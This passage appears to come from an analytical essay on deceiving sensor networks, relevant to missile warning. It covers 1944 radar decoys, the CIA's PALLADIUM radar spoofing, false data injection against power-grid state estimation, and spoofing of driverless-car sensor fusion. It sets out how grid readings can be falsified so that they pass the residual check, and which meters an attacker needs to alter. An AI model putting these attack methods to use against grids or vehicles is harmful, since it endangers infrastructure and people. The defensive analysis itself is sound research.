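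Further east, the Allies wanted the Germans to have some working radars. Most of those around Le Havre, close to Taxable's destination, had escaped damage. Aircraft over the Channel jammed only lightly on that side, so that German operators could detect the false fleets through the interference. German patrol aircraft had working radar too. One Moonshine operator with Glimmer picked up signals from eight of them in two hours and answered seven.

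An observer at sea in daylight could have exposed the decoys at once, but it was dark, and *Battle Summary 39* notes that bad weather had kept the usual German patrol boats in harbour. Allied fighters also drove off some of the aircraft. Ghost Bombers' *Postscript* describes two German reconnaissance planes that took off at 4.14 in the morning, ran into 21 American fighters and turned back after eight minutes. The Germans had therefore lost most of the observers who could have recognised the decoys, while some of the sensors that the Allies knew how to deceive were still working.

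### What the Germans did

German radar operators reported Glimmer's phantom fleet, their commanders put the coast around Calais and Dunkirk on full invasion alert, and aircraft and fast boats went out to search. Decrypted signals published by Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, record part of the naval response. One relays a torpedo-boat flotilla's report of destroyers west of Boulogne, and another reports that eight torpedo boats had left the port.

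Critics of the plan had asked Cockburn what would happen if German airmen flew out and found an empty sea. He replied that once headquarters had drawn an arrow on the map for an invasion force, the staff would sooner believe the airmen had got lost in the dark. He was partly right. At 10.15 that morning, about six hours after the decoys finished, the German air force's forward headquarters logged a message that reports of ships off Calais and Dunkirk had "so far" not been confirmed.

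It is less clear how much the Germans believed. The eight boats left Boulogne at 5.10, roughly an hour after the decoys had finished, and went south. By 7.30 the German naval command in the west had concluded that the coast as far as Boulogne seemed free of the enemy, and that the destroyers reported there appeared unconnected with the landings. The message at 10.15 may show lingering worry, or only that nobody had yet removed the report from the list. Glimmer certainly caused an alert and a search, and perhaps some hours of doubt. According to *Battle Summary 39*, the diversions were mainly meant to delay German reserves. The naval signals contain no evidence of such a delay, although evidence about army units would more likely be in army records.

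Taxable was bigger and approached a stretch of coast where most of the radars still worked, yet it caused almost no reaction. Its crews noticed some searchlights and occasional gunfire, but no known German report clearly refers to it. In one decrypted signal, sent at about five in the morning, German time, the navy reported that its vessels were operating against landing formations between Le Havre and Saint-Vaast "and off Dieppe". Nobody landed at Dieppe, about 50 kilometres up the coast from Fécamp, so there is a faint possibility that this is a garbled trace of Taxable, but it could just as easily be the ordinary confusion of that night. A third diversion, Big Drum, sent four launches without any foil-dropping aircraft to distract the radar stations near Barfleur. The Germans did not respond even when the launches moved closer.

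The phantom fleets also did little to distract Admiral Krancke, who commanded the German navy in the west. *Battle Summary 39* says he learned at 3.09 of ten large craft off the Normandy coast. *The Neptune Assaults*, a US Navy history, puts the report an hour earlier. Both list his orders, which sent the reconnaissance flotillas to Normandy, where the real fleet was.

Later claims for the deception go further. Admiral Ramsay, the Allied naval commander, wrote that radio countermeasures and the diversions had left the Germans unsure where the landings would come, even after they knew an invasion was in progress. But *The Neptune Assaults* quotes him as saying that no single factor could explain the surprise, and he also credited the long-running cover plan, Allied control of the air and the bad weather. Griffiths (2015), a radar engineer at University College London, concludes from once-secret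 documents that the deception operations as a whole played a major role in the success of D-Day. That may well be right, but those operations included months of false evidence about an invasion army in south-east England, and they could have succeeded even if the two phantom fleets had added little.

In two smaller episodes that day, physical checks quickly showed whether reported threats were real. At about 2.20 in the morning, German time, a commander in Normandy reported that some of the supposed parachutists were straw dummies. Six minutes later the same command reported that it had captured real ones and that landings were continuing, so finding the dummies had not led it to dismiss the other reports. Later that morning a radar on Guernsey detected scattered targets at sea. Lookouts saw nothing despite good visibility, and the island's commander reported the area free of the enemy.

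### An aircraft made of delayed echoes

In the early 1960s the CIA was building a fast, high-flying spy plane and wanted to know whether Soviet radars would detect it. Poteat (2014) describes in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence* how he devised Project PALLADIUM, which showed Soviet radar operators false aircraft of various sizes to find the smallest they could detect.

The equipment received a radar's pulse, delayed it and sent it back. A radar works out the distance R of an object from the time t between sending a pulse and receiving the echo:

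R = ct/2,

where c is the speed of light. Each extra microsecond of delay therefore moves the false aircraft 150 metres further away. To imitate an aircraft approaching at 250 metres a second, the delay has to shrink by about 1.7 microseconds every second. The strength of the returned signal determines how large the aircraft seems.

The CIA also had to find out which false aircraft the Soviet operators had noticed, and this was harder than making them. Poteat's group eventually discovered that certain Soviet communications links carried reports of what the radars were tracking. Each operation therefore included a team from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to listen to those links.

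During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a destroyer from Key West stayed below the horizon of the radars near Havana, with only its PALLADIUM antenna exposed, and created a false radar target that looked like an American fighter about to fly over the island. Meanwhile, a submarine slipped into Havana Bay. It was to surface and release balloon-borne metal spheres of different sizes into the false aircraft's path. The planners expected the early-warning radar to track the intruder and the anti-aircraft missile crews to switch on their own radars, which would also detect the spheres. Russian and Spanish linguists on the destroyer would listen for the crews' reports of the spheres. The smallest sphere reported would indicate the size of the smallest aircraft the crews could track.

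Spheres suit this kind of measurement because they look the same from every direction. A metal sphere much larger than the radar's wavelength has a radar cross-section of πr², the area of a circle with the same radius. A sphere one metre across therefore has a cross-section of about 0.8 square metres.

Cuban fighters took off to intercept the intruder, and the PALLADIUM operators kept the false aircraft just ahead of them. Then the NSA team heard one of the pilots tell his controllers that he had the aircraft in sight and was about to make a firing pass. Poteat nodded to the engineer, who switched the system off.

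The CIA had spoofed only the radar, and the pilot then reported seeing the aircraft. A simple corroboration rule would have treated the radar track and his sighting as confirmation of the intruder. But the controllers had used the false track to tell him where to fly and what to look for, so his report was not independent evidence. The plan also put metal spheres in the false aircraft's path, and a pilot expecting a fighter might have mistaken one for the aircraft, though Poteat does not suggest this.

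### Two participants and two versions

Poteat published this story about half a century after the event, and it is an unusually good story. Some support comes from T. D. Barnes, who also worked on PALLADIUM and spoke to the defence news site The War Zone for its article *Area 51 Veteran And CIA Electronic Warfare Pioneer Weigh In On Navy UFO Encounters*. Barnes recalled a pilot claiming to see one of the false targets and have a lock on it. In his version, the pilot was Russian and flew a MiG-15, and the equipment was on a C-97. The article dates the start of operations against radar in Cuba to 1960.

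There may have been two such incidents, or one that changed in the retelling. Barnes's version makes it more likely that PALLADIUM drew in at least one pilot, but it does not confirm the destroyer, the submarine or the moment the engineer switched off the system. Poteat also described the spheres to The War Zone, which shows that he told the story consistently but adds no new witness. The NSA team's record of the pilot's words would be much better evidence than either man's memory.

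The main finding of Poteat's group was that Soviet radars would detect and track the new spy plane as soon as it came over the horizon. This finding is more credible because it disappointed the project's funders. According to The War Zone, no official crewed surveillance flights over Russia followed.

### What the deceivers needed

Both deceptions began with detailed knowledge of the sensors. Cockburn practised on captured radars. The CIA flew aircraft fitted with laboratory instruments along the edges of Communist territory to measure how strongly the Soviet radars transmitted and where their beams reached. Poteat asked for a brick from the German factory that had supplied the bricks for one antenna's base, and used it for scale to work out the antenna's size from a photograph.

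They differed most in feedback. Glimmer's crews followed a timetable and had little idea whether anyone ashore believed in their fleet. British codebreakers could read some of the German reaction, but not in time to help. Decrypts probably often reached the Admiralty around half an hour after interception. Bletchley Park's published list usually shows a delay of at least two hours and twenty minutes, but it probably mixes two clocks, because the German times quoted in the messages run about two hours ahead of the interception times. Even so, the report of destroyers off Boulogne reached the Admiralty well after the decoys had finished. Cockburn had to rely on rehearsal instead of feedback, and had no way of knowing on the night that Taxable was going unnoticed.

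In PALLADIUM the feedback arrived within seconds, and the operators used it to steer the false aircraft and then remove it before the pilot could find out that nothing was there. The same method worked with real aircraft. When an American plane over the Sea of Japan suddenly dropped 5,000 feet and climbed again, an NSA listening post heard the Soviets report the change. From this, the CIA learned that the radar could measure height as well as distance and direction.

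Each deception also matched something the victims already feared. Griffiths's article *The D-day deception operations TAXABLE and GLIMMER* (2015) quotes a report by Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, from the day before the landings. He still expected the attack on a stretch of coast that began at the Scheldt. In Cuba, an American fighter heading for the island was plausible during the missile crisis.

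The phantom fleets headed for a plausible place, but the Germans did not expect an invasion that night. *Battle Summary 39* records that their forecasters had ruled out a landing on 5 or 6 June because of the weather. When Krancke heard that the BBC had broadcast reports of an imminent invasion, he thought it unlikely that the Allies would announce it in advance. These doubts may help to explain why two of the three diversions attracted so little notice.

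### The same conditions in missile warning

An adversary could learn a good deal about early-warning radars from outside, since they are too large to hide and anyone in range can measure their signals. Infrared satellites are harder to study this way because they send out no pulses. A device like PALLADIUM would not work on them, since it needs a pulse to send back. An adversary would also be very unlikely to have a captured satellite, or a copy of the software that processes its data, to rehearse on.

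The false echo off Cuba came from the direction of the destroyer, so the false aircraft could appear only along that line. Poteat recalls that it was hard to keep the destroyer, the submarine and the false aircraft lined up with the radar. A second radar some distance away would have placed the aircraft somewhere else or not detected it at all. Comparing tracks from separate radars would therefore expose a deception that relies on one transmitter.

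The US Navy has worked on deceiving several sensors at once in war at sea. The War Zone describes a system called NEMESIS, which links decoys, uncrewed craft and electronic-warfare equipment so that many sensors spread over a large area report the same phantom ships and aircraft. If it works as described, radars at different sites are no longer enough to expose a false target. But the sensors NEMESIS deceives are within reach of the fleet's drones and decoys. A deceiver could not easily place equipment around all the sensors of a missile warning network, least of all around satellites 36,000 kilometres up.

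In 1944 the Allies made deception easier by destroying most of the sensors that might have contradicted the decoys. The German navy noted on 5 June that the Allies clearly meant to wipe out the radars between Dunkirk and Cherbourg, but because the war was already under way, the attacks revealed little about when or where the landing would come. A state that began destroying another's warning radars in peacetime would cause an alarm. Even if it wanted that alarm, its opponent would be responding to a real attack on the radars as well as to the false one.

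The deceiver would also get little feedback. Poteat's group had already considered watching for secondary reactions when an opponent encrypts its messages. A missile alert produces some of these, such as bomber crews starting their engines in June 1980. Someone watching an air base might learn that an alarm had gone off, but not which sensors had reported an attack or what the commanders thought of it. That would be little help in correcting a deception under way. It could be more useful to an adversary who tried small deceptions over several years and recorded which ones produced a visible response. Commanders can make such probing less informative by checking a doubtful warning without moving any forces, though those forces lose time if the warning is real.

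Someone trying to deceive a missile warning system would have one advantage the Allies lacked. German commanders had several hours to send out boats and aircraft, and daylight was coming. A false missile attack might have to remain convincing for only a few minutes.

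## False readings that pass a power grid's consistency check

A power grid's control centre uses an exact calculation to check that its meter readings are consistent. Every few minutes, a computer takes readings from hundreds or thousands of meters and works out whether any single state of the grid could have produced them all. The formula is in textbooks, whereas the deceivers of 1944 and 1962 had to guess how their opponents would compare reports. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker who knows the grid's configuration and can alter the right meters can give the control centre a false picture of the grid without changing the result of the check at all.

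### How the control centre checks its meters

Electricity flows along transmission lines between junctions called buses. Operators need to know the voltage at each bus, including its angle, which is how far the alternating voltage there runs ahead of or behind the voltage elsewhere. Differences in angle drive power along the lines. Most meters measure the power, and a computer works backwards from their readings to the angles, a process called state estimation. Operators use the result to decide, for example, whether a generator should produce more. Jolfaei and Kant, in *On the Silent Perturbation of State Estimation in Smart Grid*, explain that if a false estimate showed a drop in voltage, the control system might start extra generators or cut off some customers unnecessarily.

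In its simplest form, the model is

z = Hx + e.

Here x is the list of n unknown quantities, z is the list of m meter readings, and e is the list of meter errors. H is a table of numbers with a row for each meter and a column for each unknown. It depends on which buses the lines connect and how easily each line carries power. There are more readings than unknowns, so the computer finds the values of x that fit the readings best:

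x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz.

W gives accurate meters more weight than poor ones. Multiplying H by the estimate x̂ gives the readings that the meters should have shown if the estimate were right. The residual r measures the overall gap between those readings and the actual ones:

r = ‖z − Hx̂‖,

which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If r exceeds a threshold τ, the computer reports bad data. Since no meter is perfect, operators set τ high enough that honest readings seldom exceed it. Published tests often allow a false alarm 5 per cent of the time.

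For example, suppose three equally accurate meters measure two unknowns, x1 and x2. The first meter reads x1, the second reads x2, and the third reads x1 minus x2. If the true values are 5 and 3 and the meters make no errors, they read (5, 3, 2) and the residual is zero.

Now someone changes the first reading to 9. The third meter should then read 6, but it still reads 2. The best-fitting estimate puts x1 at about 7.67 and x2 at about 4.33. Each reading differs from the value implied by that estimate by about 1.33, so the residual is about 2.31. If the meters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, a threshold of 0.59 gives false alarms 5 per cent of the time, and the residual is far above that threshold.

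The check can detect an error, but with only one spare reading it can't identify the faulty meter. Real grids have many spare readings, so the computer can usually remove the reading that fits worst and try again. By 2009 engineers also had methods for handling several bad readings whose errors agree with one another. Liu and colleagues pointed out that all these methods detect bad readings by the same test of the residual. An attacker can therefore avoid triggering the search for a bad meter by using false readings that don't change the residual.

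### Why the false readings pass

Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by c, a list of errors of the attacker's own choosing. The attacker multiplies c by H and adds the result, a = Hc, to the honest readings. The computer then calculates a new estimate from z + Hc:

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c = x̂ + c.

The estimate has moved by exactly c. The differences between the readings and the new estimate are

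(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The two Hc terms cancel, so the differences are unchanged, and so is the residual. The false readings therefore pass whenever the original readings would have passed, whatever the threshold.

In the example, an attacker who wants to raise x1 by 4 and leave x2 unchanged chooses c = (4, 0). Then Hc is (4, 0, 4), and the readings become (9, 3, 6). They fit x1 = 9 and x2 = 3 exactly, so the residual is zero.

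Untampered meters would give these readings if x1 really were 9. A pass means only that some state of the grid could have produced the readings. More accurate meters would let operators lower the threshold, but that would not help, because the attack adds nothing to the residual. Genuine readings and false readings of this kind pass equally often, so the likelihood ratio used earlier for missile warning is one here, and a pass is not evidence for either.

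### How many meters the attacker needs

Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test grids, with between 9 and 300 buses. The largest has 299 unknown angles and 1,122 meter readings. In each grid, an attacker who didn't care where the error occurred needed to alter only four meters. A bus at the end of a single line affects only four readings: the flow at each end of the line, and the power entering or leaving the grid at each of the two buses. An ordinary computer of the time found a suitable set of meters in about a tenth of a second.

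A targeted error is harder to produce. To shift one chosen angle in the 300-bus grid by a chosen amount without disturbing any other estimate, the attacker usually needed about 10 of the 1,122 meters, and never as many as 40. If the attacker could disturb other estimates too, 27 meters were always enough. Falsifying ten angles at once took between 55 and 140 meters.

These small numbers apply only when the attacker can choose which meters to alter, such as those next to one bus. An attacker limited to whatever meters are accessible needs far more. An attacker who controlled a random 30 per cent of the meters had about a 60 per cent chance of finding an undetectable attack on the 300-bus grid, but only about 10 per cent on the 118-bus grid. Liu and colleagues also proved that control of any m − n + 1 meters is enough for an undetectable attack. That is two of the three meters in the small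 example and 824 of the 1,122 in the largest grid.

### Knowledge and access

The attacker must know the grid's configuration, which determines H, and must be able to alter readings before the computer uses them. The journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter's *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011), explains more fully why both are difficult. The configuration changes often, through daily maintenance and unexpected breakdowns, and normally only the control centres have the current version. Many meters are in guarded substations. Experienced operators might also notice something odd even though the readings had passed the check.

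Attackers may be able to get around both obstacles, at least in part. In 2009 the same researchers pointed to a mapping system that listed every power plant, major substation and high-voltage line in North America. It would show the grid's layout, but not which lines were out of service on a given day. Readings may also be easier to alter on their way to the control centre than at the meter. Jolfaei and Kant note that one protocol for sending readings makes tamper protection optional when messages must arrive very quickly.

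They also think it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows H exactly. If the attacker's version of H is slightly wrong, the false readings leave a residual that grows with the error the attacker wants to cause, so small errors can pass the check where large ones would not. Jolfaei and Kant describe an attacker who exploits this by shifting the estimate in many small steps, and they propose a statistical test on the residuals to detect such attacks.

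### Protecting enough meters

Operators can make some meters impossible to alter, but how well this defence works depends heavily on which ones they choose. Suppose the operator in the example protects only the third meter, which reads x1 minus x2. The attacker can still add (4, 4, 0), which produces readings of (9, 7, 2). The protected meter correctly reads 2, but 9 minus 7 is also 2, so the correct reading appears to confirm the two false ones.

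If the operator protects the first two meters instead, no undetectable attack remains. Those meters determine x1 and x2 directly, so any change to the third would contradict them. In this small grid, protecting any two meters would be enough.

*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* gives the general rule that protecting a set of "basic" measurements, which together determine all the unknowns, is both necessary and sufficient. If the protected meters leave even one combination of unknowns undetermined, the attacker can change that combination freely, as with (4, 4, 0). In the 300-bus grid, a basic set has 299 readings, about 27 per cent of all readings.

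Operators can also measure some of the unknowns directly with instruments that record voltage angles. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) offers fast methods for choosing which meters to protect and where to put such instruments. In *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025), Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor object that tamper-proof and encrypted equipment is expensive to install. The mathematics guarantees safety only if the protection holds, and Jolfaei and Kant doubt that any meter can be completely secure against a powerful enough adversary.

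### Changing the grid in secret

Another defence is to make controlled changes to the grid or its data network that invalidate what an attacker has learned. *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this moving-target defence. The usual method is to change the electrical properties of some lines. *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) credits Morrow and colleagues with the idea and describes the equipment, small devices that hang from a power line and alter its impedance. Utilities use these devices mainly to steer power around bottlenecks. Each adjustment changes some of the numbers in H to values that the operator knows and the attacker, ideally, does not.

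Suppose the operator in the example adjusts a line so that the third meter reads 1.5 times the difference between x1 and x2. If the true values are still 5 and 3, the correct readings are now (5, 3, 3). An attacker who adds the old (4, 0, 4) produces (9, 3, 7), but the third reading would have to be 9 to match the first two, so the residual is about 0.85. The table gives the residual for this and some other attacks, before and after the change.

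| Added to the honest readings | Residual before the change | Residual after the change |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | 2.31 | 2.56 |
| (4, 0, 4) | 0 | 0.85 |
| (4, 4, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 0, 6) | 1.15 | 0 |

With the meter errors assumed earlier, the check would catch the old attack about four times in five. With a smaller adjustment, where the third meter read 1.1 times the difference, the residual would be only about 0.22, and the check would catch the attack about one time in nine, not much more often than it raises a false alarm. An attack rebuilt for the new setting (last row) passes as easily as the original did before the change.

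The attack (4, 4, 0) passes in both cases because it does not affect the difference that the third meter measures. Sun, Esnaola and Poor (2024), in *Stealth Attacks Against Moving Target Defense for Smart Grid*, proved that this weakness is general. An attacker who knows the original configuration and which lines the operator alters can pass the check without knowing the size of the changes, by leaving the reported power flow on those lines unchanged. The operator can rule out this method by altering enough lines to link every bus in the grid (a spanning tree). That takes 117 of the 186 lines in the 118-bus grid and 299 of the 411 in the 300-bus grid.

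Larger changes to the grid's configuration also cost more, because they move the grid away from its cheapest way of running. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids* (2018) compares the readings that fit the old configuration with those that fit the new one. The further apart the two sets are, the harder it is for an attack designed for the old configuration to pass the check, so the operator has to weigh detection against operating cost.

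Chen and colleagues tested the defence against a more capable attacker, who evades both the residual check and a neural network trained to spot false data. On their own, line changes worked only if they were large and therefore expensive. A pool of differently trained networks caught these attacks with up to 94.2 per cent accuracy. Combining the pool with moderate line changes raised the accuracy above 99 per cent and added little to the cost of generation.

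### Learning the configuration from the readings

Secret changes are useful only until the attacker works them out. Research from 2026 suggests that an attacker who can collect enough readings may not need the control centre's files.

Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, trained a neural network on up to 1,440 past sets of simulated readings from each of several grids. They used the full nonlinear equations of alternating current instead of the linear model. They built the general form of those equations into the network, but not the values for any particular grid. At the standard size of attack, its false readings passed the residual check 95.1 per cent of the time. Genuine readings pass 95 per cent of the time by design, so the check was barely able to separate the two. The smallest falsifications passed 97 per cent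 of the time, and ones thirty times as large passed about 92 per cent.

Small false readings passed more often than genuine readings should, probably because the neural network's output contained less random error than real meters produce. The attack did worse when the neural network had fewer past readings to learn from or when the attacker could alter fewer meters. Below a certain number of meters, its success rate dropped sharply.

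In the three-meter example, the first reading minus the second minus the third equals zero for every genuine set of readings and for every false set that passes the check. In a grid, rules like this come from closed loops of lines, because the differences in angle around a loop must add up to zero. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold*, proved that in the linear model these loop rules are exactly what an attacker needs to construct every undetectable attack.

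Li and colleagues then tried to recover the rules from readings alone. They used 186 simulated sets of readings from the 118-bus grid, which has 69 independent loops. The recovered rules overlapped with the true ones by more than 99 per cent until random error reached about 6 per cent of the readings' typical size. When the error reached 10 per cent, the overlap was about 91 per cent. For the nonlinear model they also needed a map of the grid, and recovering all of that model's rules without a map remains an open problem. This is consistent with Xiao and Weng's result, because an attacker needs only some false readings that pass, not a complete description of all of them.

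The loop rules also explain why moving-target defence fails unless the operator changes how the readings relate to one another. If the operator adjusted the example so that all three meters read 1.5 times their old values, the first minus the second minus the third would still equal zero, and the old attack would still pass. Altering a line that belongs to no loop would not stop the attack either.

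The defender still has an advantage because it knows the grid's actual loops, while the attacker has only an approximation of them. *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes an attack learned from past readings that often passed the ordinary check, and a detector built on the actual loops that consistently caught it. As with the biased line-ups described earlier, a sensitive enough test can detect an imperfect fake.

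Xiao and Weng's *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) tests most directly whether the defence lasts. They put adjustable devices on about a fifth of the lines in the 118-bus grid and used generative AI to propose several good settings for each situation. The check then caught 98.5 per cent of attacks built on the old configuration, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. With an older method that calculates a single best setting, it caught 95.7 per cent.

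They then let the attacker collect readings after the changes and learn from them. Detection fell as the readings accumulated, and it fell fastest with the older method. That method tends to choose similar settings when demand is similar, so the attacker could reuse what it had learned. Choosing at random among the good settings slowed the fall considerably but did not stop it. Xiao and Weng cite an earlier analysis suggesting that hourly changes may be practical, given how long an attacker needs to learn a new configuration.

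Even the 98.5 per cent applies only to an attacker with out-of-date knowledge. The grid had 37 of the devices, far fewer than the 117 needed to link all its buses. Sun and colleagues' theorem, which covers the linear model, implies that an attacker who knew where the devices were could avoid them. Their positions may be hard to hide because the devices hang on power lines in the open. All these experiments used simulated grids, so they show which attacks are possible under the equations, but not how often a real attacker would succeed.

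### What carries over to missile warning

The result most relevant to missile warning is that agreement among sensors does not prove that their reports are true. An intruder who can write both the satellite and the radar reports can make them fit one imaginary attack, much as the test data did in 1979. The work on alternating current shows that nonlinear physics does not by itself prevent this, and the equations for a missile's path are in textbooks.

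In the 300-bus grid, an attacker needs to change only a small number of meters to make a false angle pass the check, because more than a thousand other meters would read the same whether the angle was real or false. A false missile likewise has to appear only to the sensors that would detect a real one, so a radar facing another direction should report nothing in either case.

Protecting a sensor does not help if its reading would be the same whether the attack was real or false. The third meter in the example was secure and accurate, yet it still supported the false readings. Protected detonation sensors would likewise read the same in either case until the moment of impact. The direct sensor lines of 1979 were more useful because they contradicted the false display at once.

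The theorem does not apply to missile warning. It covers linear systems in which a fixed table of numbers relates thousands of continuous readings to a few hundred unknowns. Missile warning has no such table for the whole network. Its sensors report rare events at different times and in different forms, and people make part of the comparison. The figure of 10 meters in 1,122 therefore cannot be used to estimate how many satellites or radars an adversary would have to compromise.

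The grid attack also corresponds to intrusion rather than spoofing, because someone using a decoy or a false echo can't simply add 4 to each of two reports.

An attacker would also find it harder to learn from past data in missile warning. A grid produces new readings every few minutes, and they describe the same kind of situation the attacker wants to fake. Missile warning sensors record test launches and satellites but have never recorded a mass nuclear attack, so an attacker would have to build a fake from theory or stolen exercise data. The defenders have no genuine example either, so a fake would only have to match what they expect an attack to look like.

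Moving-target defence has no exact counterpart in missile warning, because nobody can secretly change how a missile flies, although a warning centre could choose some of its checks at random. A grid operator can change the settings every hour so that an attacker's knowledge becomes outdated, and the patient attacker whom Jolfaei and Kant describe can shift an estimate over many rounds. Neither is possible in the half hour of a missile attack.

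## Sensors merged by software in driverless cars and Chinese missile warning

The meters in a power grid all measure electricity, and a published formula compares their readings. A driverless car is closer to a missile warning system in one respect, because its sensors rely on different physical effects and it has to work out whether they have detected the same object. Many cars do this with a neural network, which learns from examples how to combine the data, so engineers can't simply read off the rule it follows. Researchers have tried to deceive such systems in dozens of published experiments, and some Chinese military researchers want to use software to merge missile warning data too.

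### Merging data early or late

Most of the experiments on merged data use a camera and a LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. A computer calculates distances from those times, much as in radar, and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points. The camera records colour and shape in fine detail, but a single camera can't measure distance directly.

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, which draws boxes around the objects it finds. The software then checks whether the boxes match. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on driverless cars, give a typical rule. The software projects the LiDAR box onto the camera image and accepts the pair as one object if

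(area where the boxes overlap) / (total area the two boxes cover) > τ,

where τ is a threshold that the engineers choose. Two boxes of equal size that overlap by half have a ratio of one third. This is a corroboration rule, and it works on two separate conclusions. If the software saves them, an engineer can look up later which sensors detected the object and where each one placed it.

Early fusion merges raw data or simple features before the software detects any objects. In one common version, the software finds the image pixel that corresponds to each LiDAR point and attaches visual features from that pixel to the point. A single detector then produces one list of objects from the combined data. This means there are no separate camera and LiDAR detections to compare at the time, although someone who kept the original recordings could run separate detectors on them later.

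The fusion labels do not reliably show what information a system keeps from each sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also describes mid-level fusion, in which separate networks process each sensor's data and their intermediate results are merged. One system it classes as late fusion also merges features, but nearer the end of processing. Neither arrangement necessarily produces a separate list of objects from each sensor.

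Engineers still have good reasons to merge data early. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, explain that a network can combine the data more deeply than a fixed rule can, which may make it more accurate. But fixed rules applied at the end are easier to inspect and correct, and engineers can write safety requirements into them.

### A phantom in 400 scenes

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, asked whether an attacker could defeat this redundancy by making the camera and the LiDAR both detect the same nonexistent object. They imagined an attacker at the roadside using an infrared laser to project a pattern into the camera's view and a transmitter to put false points into the LiDAR data. They altered recorded data to look as it might if both devices had worked, without building either one.

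The researchers used 400 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of camera and LiDAR recordings from real roads. They inserted a phantom car into 200 scenes and a phantom pedestrian into the other 200, at a plausible spot 20 to 40 metres ahead. Each phantom consisted of an image patch and a cluster of LiDAR points, positioned so that the points fell on the patch. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported the right class of object in the intended place with a confidence score above 0.5.

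The attack succeeded in 342 scenes, or 85.5 per cent. The detector reported 176 of the 200 phantom cars (88 per cent) and 166 of the 200 phantom pedestrians (83 per cent). The average score was 0.75 for the cars and 0.56 for the pedestrians. Khan and Hasan call both scores high, but at least half of the detected phantom pedestrians scored 0.56 or less, so a threshold of 0.6 would have removed them.

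These figures show that the detector accepts well-made false data, but not that agreement between the sensors made any difference. Testing that would require running the same scenes with only the false LiDAR points and again with only the false image, and Khan and Hasan report no such runs. The LiDAR points alone might have produced phantoms in 85 per cent of scenes, in which case this was an ordinary attack on one sensor.

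There is reason to suspect that the detector relied on LiDAR alone. It was PointPillars, which Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018) introduced as a LiDAR-only method. Khan and Hasan describe attaching camera features to the LiDAR points before the detector receives them. That is possible, but the detector would have to learn to use those features, and Khan and Hasan don't explain how they trained it to. One of their illustrations shows a phantom pedestrian appearing after they inserted false LiDAR points, and the caption mentions no change to the camera image.

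The false points were also unusually realistic, because Khan and Hasan took them from real cars and pedestrians in KITTI's training scenes. A detector that reports a car when it receives the points of a real car is working as designed, and this one may have been trained on some of the same examples.

The survey, which Khan and Hasan wrote with a third researcher, includes a version of the test on a single scene. The phantom pedestrian scored 0.74 and a real car 0.43, again without a control. Khan and colleagues acknowledge three obstacles to a physical attack. Car cameras have filters that block much infrared light, a strong laser may saturate the camera instead of drawing a recognisable shape, and the two false signals would have to occur within roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other.

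### When the second sensor helps

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) had already made the comparison missing here, using a different attack, in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. They added false points to the LiDAR data, left the camera images unchanged, and tested three detectors that use only LiDAR, including PointPillars, and several that also use a camera.

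A phantom car 5 to 8 metres ahead had a high success rate against the LiDAR-only detectors once it contained 60 or more points. The same attack generally succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time against three of the camera-LiDAR systems. A fourth, EPNet, remained vulnerable, but nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false even without an attack. The camera showed an empty road where the LiDAR data showed a car, and most of the merged systems rejected the phantom, which is good evidence for using two kinds of sensor against an adversary who can deceive only one.

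Hallyburton and colleagues then moved the false points directly into line with a real car, in front of it or behind it. A single camera can't measure distance, so its image fits a car anywhere along that line. The software matched the real car in the image with the false points in the LiDAR data and reported a car at the wrong distance. In one example, 20 false points placed about seven metres behind a real car were enough, although the car itself had returned 238.

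All eight systems they tested were vulnerable to this second attack. In more than 75 million simulated attempts against seven of them, an attacker could have used nearly every car between 15 and 40 metres away to create a phantom. A car counted as usable if any combination of distance and number of points worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often. The researchers also used real hardware to move a cluster of false points nearer to or further from a target car, though the LiDAR under attack was stationary.

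The camera was uncompromised and accurate throughout, but its report supported the phantom because it would have been the same wherever the car was. The protected third meter in the power grid example failed for the same reason. Something similar could happen in missile warning if a satellite detected a real test launch while an adversary was feeding false echoes to a radar. A rule that checked only whether both sensors had reported a missile at about the right time might count that as confirmation. Comparing the two trajectories would make the deception much harder.

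A merged system may also rely little on one of its sensors. In October 2026 Zhou and colleagues reported testing five systems that combine a camera with a car radar by altering one sensor's data at a time. Two of the systems, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects. The table shows the drop in their average precision, a standard score for finding objects correctly.

| System | False radar points added, equal to 50% of the originals | 70% of radar points removed | Camera image heavily blurred |
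|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | 2% | 3% | 25% |
| CRN | 7% | 3% | 25% |

Adding fewer false radar points, 10 per cent, raised both scores slightly, so the smallest differences probably mean little. Among the systems that estimate distance, the worst affected made errors about five times as large when the camera image was heavily blurred. A blurred image and a false echo can't be compared on a common scale, but the result of removing most of the radar data is strong evidence that these systems based nearly all their conclusions on the camera, even though they received data from both sensors.

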